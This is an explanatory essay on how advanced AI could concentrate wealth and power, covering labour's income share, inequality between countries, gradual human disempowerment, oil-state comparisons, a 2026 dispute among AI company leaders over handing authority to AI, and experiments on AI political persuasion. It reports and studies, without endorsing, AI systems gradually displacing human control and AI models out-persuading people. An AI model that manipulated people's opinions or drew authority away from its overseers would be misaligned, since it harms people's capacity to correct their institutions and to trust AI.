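A country can hold fair elections while most of its citizens lose their place in the economy, as in the imagined society where a few families own the machines and end up with almost everything. This would require income to shift from work to property and the property to stay in few hands, but it would not require a coup or a takeover of the courts.

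### How income divides between labour and capital

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of capital. Capital here means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to factory equipment. In developed countries the capital share has historically moved between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

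Automation can lower wages by competing with workers for their jobs, or raise them by making workers more productive and creating new tasks. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over the simpler parts of accounting and let accountants do more. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, also cites an experiment in which professionals wrote short reports and analyses with and without AI. The AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and the people who had done worst without it improved most.

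Wages rise most for work that is scarce and still necessary. If AI could do everything in a hospital except nursing, each new treatment would need nurses to deliver it, and hospitals would bid up nurses' pay. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could even rise then. It would fall once machines could do the nursing too.

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. In a standard model, the two kinds of income are related as follows:

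capital income ÷ labour income = A × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Here σ is the elasticity and A is a constant that depends on technology. Suppose capital earns 40% of income and capital per worker then doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the capital share falls to 25%, because extra machines add little output without more workers to use them. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to about 49%. Accumulating capital raises its owners' share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

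### A worked example

Suppose that everyone earns the same amount from work and that the richest tenth of people own 70% of the capital. Their share of all income is then:

richest tenth's share = 0.1 × labour share + 0.7 × capital share

When the labour share of income is 60%, the richest tenth receive 6% of all income from work and 28% from capital, for a total of 34%. If the labour share falls to 20%, they receive 2% from work and 56% from capital, for a total of 58%, even though the distribution of pay and the ownership of capital haven't changed. The other nine tenths' share of income falls from 66% to 42%, so the economy would have to grow by 57% to leave them as well off as before. For people who own nothing, the economy would have to triple in size to keep their incomes the same. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

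The assumption about capital is realistic for the United States. The richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth in the Federal Reserve's latest consumer survey, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In July, Barr gave a lower figure of 59%, from another Federal Reserve dataset. The assumption about pay is unrealistic because some people earn far more than others. If AI mainly replaced highly paid professionals, it could narrow that gap and offset part of the effect.

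The example also treats all capital alike. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy. Fewer people own shares in the companies that do make them, and in 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock at all.

### How far machines could replace workers

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. His argument depends on capital substituting easily for labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), but they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that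 substitution was hard, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that the economy was short of it.

Trammell and Patel argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robots would end the scarcity of labour. Robots would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest during the transition, or to whichever of their heirs saved and invested most. They do not predict when such AI will arrive.

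The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could increase capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. Albrecht says that would happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing forever relative to labour. The second would require the return on new machines to stay above what savers demand, however many machines already exist. Any lasting shortage, for example of land, could lower the return and stop the growth.

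Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and its owner wants a return of 4%. To be worth buying, it has to earn $14,000 in a year if it loses 10% of its value that year, and $44,000 if better models make it lose 40%. Investors would therefore stop adding robots sooner, and the capital share might settle at 50%, 60% or 70%. But robots that build robots could make replacements much cheaper, as Albrecht acknowledges. Nobody has data on which effect would be stronger, because the estimates of elasticity all come from economies in which machines could not do most human work.

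Albrecht is right that a rising capital share need not reach 100%, but inequality could become severe long before that. With a capital share of 70%, the richest tenth in the worked example would receive 52% of all income. The disagreement matters more for whether ordinary people could still earn a living. Even if machines could perfectly substitute for workers, people could still charge as much for their work as the equivalent machine would cost. But *AI-Enabled Coups* cited an estimate that mass production could bring the cost of running a humanoid robot below $1 an hour, and few people could live on that wage.

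Some customers might pay more for work done by a human. Ben Thompson, who makes his living writing a newsletter, thinks people who make content could gain a lot, though he admits in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that this may be wishful thinking. Demand for human performers, priests or carers could keep labour's share of income well above zero. The number of people this demand could support would depend on how much the owners of capital wanted to spend on such work.

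### What the labour market shows so far

Workers' share of American income is already very low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article also reports that the share is on track to be below half for the whole year. That would be the first such year since 1929, when records began and the share was 49.5%, according to the official annual series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*.

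Most of the fall happened before capable AI existed. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and had fallen to 52.2% by 2014. It barely moved between 2022 and 2024, the first two years of widespread chatbot use. The drop of more than two points since 2024 coincides with much better AI and enormous spending on data centres, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because other things changed too.

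Phillips (2026) reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that another official measure of workers' share of income, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter. Barr said in November that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain some but not all of the long decline. He listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power.

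Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in workers' share of US income. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. Other economists, quoted by S&P Global (2026), consider AI a leading cause of the fall since the pandemic, partly because companies are spending on data centres and the returns go to shareholders. These views may be compatible, because an investment boom can shift income towards capital before AI has replaced many workers.

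A lower share also does not mean lower pay, since profits may be growing faster. The figures do not show large-scale job losses either. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but that he saw signs of AI replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can do much of the work. Major American companies have cut thousands of customer-support jobs at home. But call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

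The two trends are consistent if companies are moving work to the Philippines, and AI may be helping them do so. Fortune (2026) cites decade-old research finding that an automatic translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and an economist who thinks AI may now be making labour easier to trade across languages. Others argue that call centres will survive because of AI's weaknesses, but those weaknesses would protect jobs only until the technology improved. The Philippine growth began years before capable chatbots existed, so the total cannot show how chatbots have affected hiring since. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar firms with and without chatbots, which neither source does.

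### What could make the gap last

A large gap might not last if fortunes came and went. Piketty's best-known reason for expecting fortunes to last is that wealth can grow faster than the economy. Suppose a fortune earns 5% a year and its owner spends a fifth of that income, while the economy grows by 2%. The fortune then grows by 4% a year and doubles relative to the economy about every 36 years.

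Once nearly all income came from capital, the economy would grow about as fast as the average owner's wealth. A family would then pull ahead by saving even slightly more than others or earning slightly higher returns. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 6% and the other at 5%, the first will be 2.6 times as rich after a century and about 17 times as rich after three.

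Trammell and Patel describe the possible result using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest it might stabilise at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich kept saving at a higher rate and earning higher returns, it would continue to rise.

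The rich can earn higher returns partly because some investments are closed to everyone else. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. AI might reverse this trend by making private firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply. It would do less to close the gap in returns if the best AI advisers were expensive or reserved for a few. AI use is already uneven. Among American workers, 43% of those with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with at most a high-school education.

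New entrepreneurs currently prevent people who are already rich from taking all the gains. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that someone owns. A talented child of poor parents could then no longer get rich by working or founding a company, only through gifts, luck or inheritance. Fortunes also break up now when owners die and divide their estates, or when heirs squander them. An owner who lived indefinitely would leave no estate to divide, and one who died could appoint AI trustees to keep the heirs from spending the capital.

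This argument assumes that governments will keep protecting the same property claims for generations, through a period of enormous change. Wars, revolutions and taxes have wiped out many fortunes. For the gap to last for centuries, the political order that enforces ownership would have to last nearly as long, so the argument partly depends on the kinds of lock-in described earlier.

### Inequality between countries

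For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who produced little and could produce much more with imported machines and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this kind of catching up, because a large workforce would no longer be an advantage. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with, except in countries with valuable natural resources.

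Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a more extreme possibility, in which the leading country pulls ahead until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. Countries have usually grown by a roughly constant percentage, so one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. If AGI and robots let countries turn output directly into more labour, which then produces more output, growth could keep speeding up. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

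output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. The larger country produces 3 times as much as the smaller after 25 years, and 11 times as much after 45. The equation predicts infinite output for the larger country in year 50, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

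Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. To prevent that, a country would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up about 70% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

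No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips involves steps in many countries, so if a leading country cut itself off from trade, its output would fall sharply at first. Davidson thinks it might accept this if its economy were growing fast enough to recover within weeks or months, or it might withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy the leaders' discoveries. Even if American companies built the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. The companies would compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, and many of the resulting robots would be in Germany, building more robots. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson therefore concludes that a country could probably outgrow the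 rest of the world only through a concerted effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power or by an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* commented that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human staff would know them. That would slow leaks and spying, but rivals could still take apart a robot they had bought.

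A country might also make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available beyond it. If a country temporarily produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, other countries could later match its technology without ever matching its wealth. Davidson does not consider military intervention, although a country that expected to become permanently insignificant would have a strong reason to fight.

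### When a rich but unequal world would be a lasting loss

The usual reply to these worries is that automation would make everyone rich. Suppose that in the worked example total income grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 20%. The richest tenth would have 17 times their old income, the other nine tenths would have more than 6 times theirs on average, and people who own nothing would still have more than 3 times theirs. A government could then pay every person today's average income at a cost of 10% of total income. Someone who cares only about whether everyone has enough would see this as a great improvement.

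But inequality of income is different from inequality of status, where some people can command or exclude others, and inequality of opportunity, where people's starting positions decide where they end up. Barr connects opportunity with the expectation that children will be able to make better lives for themselves. A society could have large differences in income while its poorer members voted, argued with the rich as equals and had a fair chance of becoming rich. Another could pay people a generous allowance but let the owners of capital cancel it and leave recipients no chance of ever becoming owners themselves.

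The first society may have lost little or nothing, unless equal incomes matter for their own sake. The second is more plausibly a lasting loss, because its people, however comfortable, have permanently lost their independence and the chance to change their position. Abundance would not replace these, and it would not create more of the things that are limited by nature, such as the most beautiful beaches, which would go to the highest bidder.

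The argument from abundance therefore depends on what kind of claim people have to their share. An allowance they can defend in court and at elections, or capital of their own, would protect their status much better than charity, though people without earnings might lose the political influence they need to keep these rights. To pay for people's shares, Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive global tax on capital, but Albrecht argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as production still needed them.

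Redistribution is even harder between countries. People without capital can at least vote for a government that promises them a share of their own country's wealth, but the citizens of a poor country cannot vote in the country that owns the robots. They would also have little to bargain with once that country no longer needed their labour or markets.

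## How people could lose influence once institutions stop needing them

Even the citizens of a country that owned the robots could lose their bargaining power without anyone planning to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to keep them running, and that AI could end that dependence.

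People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or campaign for a law. They also do so just by being necessary. A shop has to stock what people with wages want to buy, and a government that ruins its workers loses its tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being necessary matters more than deliberate action, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They do not claim that today's institutions are just. Governments have seized property and organised genocides while depending on people, but that dependence still left the population some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

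### Economies, states and cultures

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest. The customer can pay mainly because they also work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so what ordinary people want largely determines what firms produce. If AI did most of the work and wages shrank, firms would have less reason to produce for ordinary people.

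Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. Companies can copy an AI system in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Labour law and payroll taxes add to the cost of employing people but not of running software. Firms that let AI choose suppliers and investments could act faster than firms where a manager must approve each decision. Expectations could speed up the change, because students will not spend years learning a trade they expect machines to take over, and employers will not pay to train them.

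Wages might give little warning, because people could be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the first part of the transition to automation and collapse before machines can do everything.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. If it is relative, people live well on investments or government payments, but a growing share of economic activity has nothing to do with what they want. If it is absolute, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because supplying people with food and housing is no longer profitable.

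States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had to educate them, and one that needed willing soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. AI could supply the revenue, administration and military force that states now get from people, for example through robot soldiers.

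If AI systems drafted statutes and decided cases, the law might become too complicated for anyone to follow without another AI system. Elections could continue while ministers asked AI which bills to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Crime might fall and public services might improve, so voters could see little to complain about.

Cultures have depended on people because ideas survived only if someone believed them and passed them on. An ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could sustain such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text became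 training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because language models could easily reproduce it.

People could lose influence over human culture even if it survived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible result with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples' artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

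### How losses in one system could spread

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers' pay and spending, and 5% from taxes on AI companies. If companies then automated most jobs, those shares could become 20% and 70%. Schools and clinics, which used to pay for themselves partly through the taxes of healthy, skilled workers, would become mostly a cost. The finance minister would worry less about a general strike than about a few companies moving their data centres abroad.

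Citizens can still vote, but the companies have more to offer the government and more to threaten it with. They lobby against rules that require human staff and pay for campaigns that present those rules as wasteful. They may also own the social media sites where people discuss the rules, since the owners of most of the largest sites have invested heavily in advanced AI. Even if nobody wants citizens to lose power, politicians relax the rules as public opinion shifts, companies automate more jobs, and the government depends on the companies even more.

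Attempts to fix one system can put more strain on another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an allowance, people would still have an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A government that policed AI-made propaganda would gain power over what people may say. Giving voters more direct control would make policy more vulnerable to manipulation of public opinion. These trade-offs do not prove that the remedies would fail. A legal right to the allowance, for example, would limit the government's leverage.

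Whether the losses build up depends on how strongly each one causes others. Suppose that people lose some influence in the economy, and that each unit of lost influence causes a further loss of f units elsewhere, which causes more losses in the same proportion. If f is below 1, then:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − f)

If each loss of influence causes another f times as large, a first loss of 10 grows to a total of 20 when f is 0.5 and 100 when f is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss could cause another, but nobody has measured anything like f. They list the search for such tipping points as future research.

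### Why rulers share power

Economists have modelled the connection between people's leverage and their rights. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a rich elite may give poorer people the vote, even though they will use it to raise taxes, because they can threaten a revolution. The threat is greater in a recession, when the poor have less to lose from upheaval. The elite could offer them money instead, but everyone knows it could stop paying once the threat passes. Extending the vote makes the promise of redistribution believable because the poorer majority will set future taxes.

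A simpler version leaves out the problem of broken promises and just compares costs. Self-interested rulers share power if:

cost of repression + (chance of revolt × loss from revolt) > cost of sharing power

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rulers would lose 20 units by sharing power. If they refuse, they lose 5 units to repression and face a 30% chance of a revolt that would take another 100. Their expected loss from refusing is 5 + 30 = 35, so they share. Now suppose that AI reduces the loss from repression to 2 and the chance of revolt to 5%. The expected loss from refusing falls to 2 + 5 = 7, so they keep power to themselves. With the loss from repression at 2, they would do better by sharing only if the chance of revolt exceeded 18%.

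AI could also reduce the damage from a revolt, since strikes do little harm if machines keep the factories running. But AI could make some kinds of sharing cheaper. If the economy grew so much that rulers would lose only 4 by giving everyone a decent income, they would do it even if refusing would lose them 7. Growth would not reduce what they stand to lose in an election. The simple model therefore suggests that rulers who no longer feared the population might still share money but not power.

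Historical evidence supports the idea that fear of revolt matters. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites in most Western societies extended voting rights in the nineteenth century to prevent unrest and revolution. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) examines transitions in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa, as well as Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, and finds that credible threats of revolution systematically led rulers to make democratic reforms pre-emptively.

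Citizens of a democracy already have the vote, but they could lose it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich attempt a coup when democracy costs them a lot in taxes, which is more likely in a very unequal society. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, then lost and regained democracy three times between 1930 and 1983. If AI made a society more unequal and repression easier, both changes would make a coup more tempting. But the model treats the rich as a single self-interested player and leaves out officials and voters who support democracy because they believe in it.

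### What oil states show

Some governments already rely largely on income other than taxes on their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most export oil. Their rulers can keep taxes low, spend heavily on supporters and pay the army well, which may weaken demands for a say in government. This is part of the political "resource curse", the idea that natural resource wealth tends to harm a country's politics.

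Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. The effect seems to depend on who receives the money. Until 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their oil industries, autocracies without oil were almost three times as likely to become democratic as those with it.

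One of the few experiments on the subject, with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, supports the idea that taxation makes people more demanding. A treatment based on taxation led the villagers to monitor officials more closely, while one based on windfall income did not.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea of a resource curse. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that researchers cannot observe, which can make comparisons between countries misleading, so they followed each country over a long period instead. They found no association between growing reliance on natural resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

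Ross and Jørgen Andersen re-examined this work in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012). As Ross describes it, they objected that the data went back to 1800, although most governments captured little of the oil money before the 1970s. When they allowed for a different effect after 1980, the result no longer held. Ross adds that a short-term rise in oil income seems to make little difference, whereas many years of high income give rulers time to build support. Ross is a party to this dispute, but a statistical review combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

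A later paper, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 compared with the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and protests for democracy became more common, as one would expect if oil money had been keeping the rulers secure. Even so, the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

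Most of this evidence is about autocracies that stayed autocratic. According to Ross, the results for countries that were already democratic are mixed. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few suggest that it strengthens rich democracies with good institutions and weakens poorer ones. The research therefore gives reason to fear that AI revenue would keep dictators in power, but much less reason to think that it would turn a well-governed democracy into a dictatorship.

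### The "intelligence curse"

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the comparison to AI. They argue that once governments and companies earn their money from AI instead of people's work, they will lose their incentive to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government would gain little revenue from paying for schools. Drago and Laine mostly imagine powerful people neglecting everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the powerful could also lose control to the systems they rely on.

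Drago and Laine do not think neglect is inevitable. They discuss research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person and long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. This fits the bargaining model, and if AI removes that threat, rulers may have less reason to provide for their people. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

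The comparison with oil understates the danger in two respects. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries, guard its palaces and do most of the work outside the oil industry, which gives them some leverage. AI that could do all of this work would remove that leverage. Oil also runs out or falls in price, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI would probably keep improving.

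In other respects, the comparison with oil may exaggerate the danger. Oil became a political problem mainly after governments took direct control of the revenue. AI profits would go first to private companies, so a government would have to tax them and might still need public support to do so. The companies could become a rival centre of power, which might restrain the government or capture it. Citizens can also use AI, unlike oil, to understand a budget or organise a campaign.

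The political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil had helped democracy in Latin America. In Ross's summary, the rich in very unequal countries fear that voters will take their property, and oil money reassures them because the government can spend it without taxing them. AI would not reassure them in this way, because they would own the AI that the government wanted to tax.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

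In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company's spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

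The report also drew on Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI when lives were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and would not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also said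 automation might need to slow or stop if it severely disrupted jobs, or if AI was building new AI without enough human supervision.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" as marketing without changing what they build. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

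Amodei, Wang and Altman all say they want people to stay in control. Even if they are sincere, gradual disempowerment could happen through the kind of delegation that Amodei considers harmless. A health ministry might let AI schedule operations, then divide the budget according to expected benefit, and then recommend which hospitals to close. Each of these is a task, but together they make up much of the country's health policy. Amodei's condition that AI stay subject to democratic processes would help if voters could still reverse the arrangement. Reversing it would require the ministry to have people who understood the AI system well enough to run the hospitals without it.

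### What people would still have

People no longer needed for work could still own property and vote, and automation could help them buy property while they still had jobs. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages, and workers could use the extra money to buy shares. This result applies to a competitive economy that still employs people, so it is more relevant early in the transition than at the end.

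Owning property might not preserve influence when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and later lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats' wealth was in land, and industry grew faster. People who held shares in the whole economy, perhaps through a public fund like Norway's, would be better protected. They would still rely on courts and governments to respect their claims.

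Votes are a stronger protection, because a majority could pass laws to tax AI companies or keep people in important posts. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state would lose less by rolling back voters' power once it no longer needed them. This is true, but it doesn't give the state a reason to do so. Politicians who owe their careers to elections, and citizens who value elections, would have reasons to keep them even if there were no longer an economic reason to.

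Societies also support many people who do not work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Most have families who work and vote, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves, so the support these groups receive does not show what would happen if almost nobody was needed. Still, laws can outlast the circumstances that produced them. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical study of capitalism, treats voting rights and constitutional social rights as ways to make concessions last after the threat of revolt has passed. Those rights would be hardest to remove where courts, parties and habits had developed around them.

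AI delegates could also represent people. If everyone had one that faithfully pursued their interests, people could take part in markets and politics that moved too fast for them to follow. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates in their proposals, but they do not think aligning individual AI systems is enough. Each delegate might correctly advise its owner to invest in the most automated companies, even though everyone would prefer a society that kept more people in charge. Good delegates might help solve this coordination problem by negotiating an agreement among their owners, but they would do less for people who had worse delegates or nothing to bargain with.

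The remaining objection is that countries and companies that keep people in charge will fall behind those that do not, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. How far behind depends on how much human control reduces output. If it permanently reduced a country's output by 2%, the country would be slightly poorer and would probably survive. If it cut annual growth from 5% to 3%, a rival that started with an economy of the same size and grew at 5% would have one nearly seven times as large after a century. Keeping people in charge of major decisions while machines did the work might reduce output only a little, but checking every machine's decision would reduce it much more. Governments can also make rules that apply to all companies, so that none gains an advantage by removing people, but doing the same between countries would take a treaty.

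*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Unrest, war, a shortage of customers or voters reacting to early losses could interrupt that progress. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk (unlikely but very harmful).

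The least supported step in the argument is the claim that people in an established democracy would become powerless once they were no longer needed. History and the research on oil support the claim that rulers who need people less can give them less, but they do not show that elections, courts and property rights would all fail together in a country where they had been working well. That would require losses in one system to spread to the others faster than people could repair them, and no one has yet measured either speed.

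## What AI could do to public debate and open inquiry

People can use votes and legal rights to undo a mistake only if they can discover it and convince others of it. AI could weaken that ability in three ways, even without a law against dissent. Whoever controls a persuasive AI system could change many people's minds. If people rely on a few similar systems, they could end up considering a narrower range of ideas. And AI trained on people's beliefs could repeat those beliefs back to them, making those beliefs harder to change. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments, but the evidence on the other two effects is much more limited.

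### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Across 76,977 responses, the AI moved opinions by about 9 points on average. The conversations averaged only nine minutes, but 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later. Conversations were also 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

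Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older version of GPT-4o. People outside large companies can therefore build persuasive AI too, and those companies can't stop them from misusing it.

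Opinions about well-known politicians may be harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2–3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved most. Lin's team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. In those experiments, people who had opposed the AI's candidate moved by up to 10 points, and about one in ten respondents changed how they said they would vote, as The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports.

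AI can now persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters tried again and remained 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

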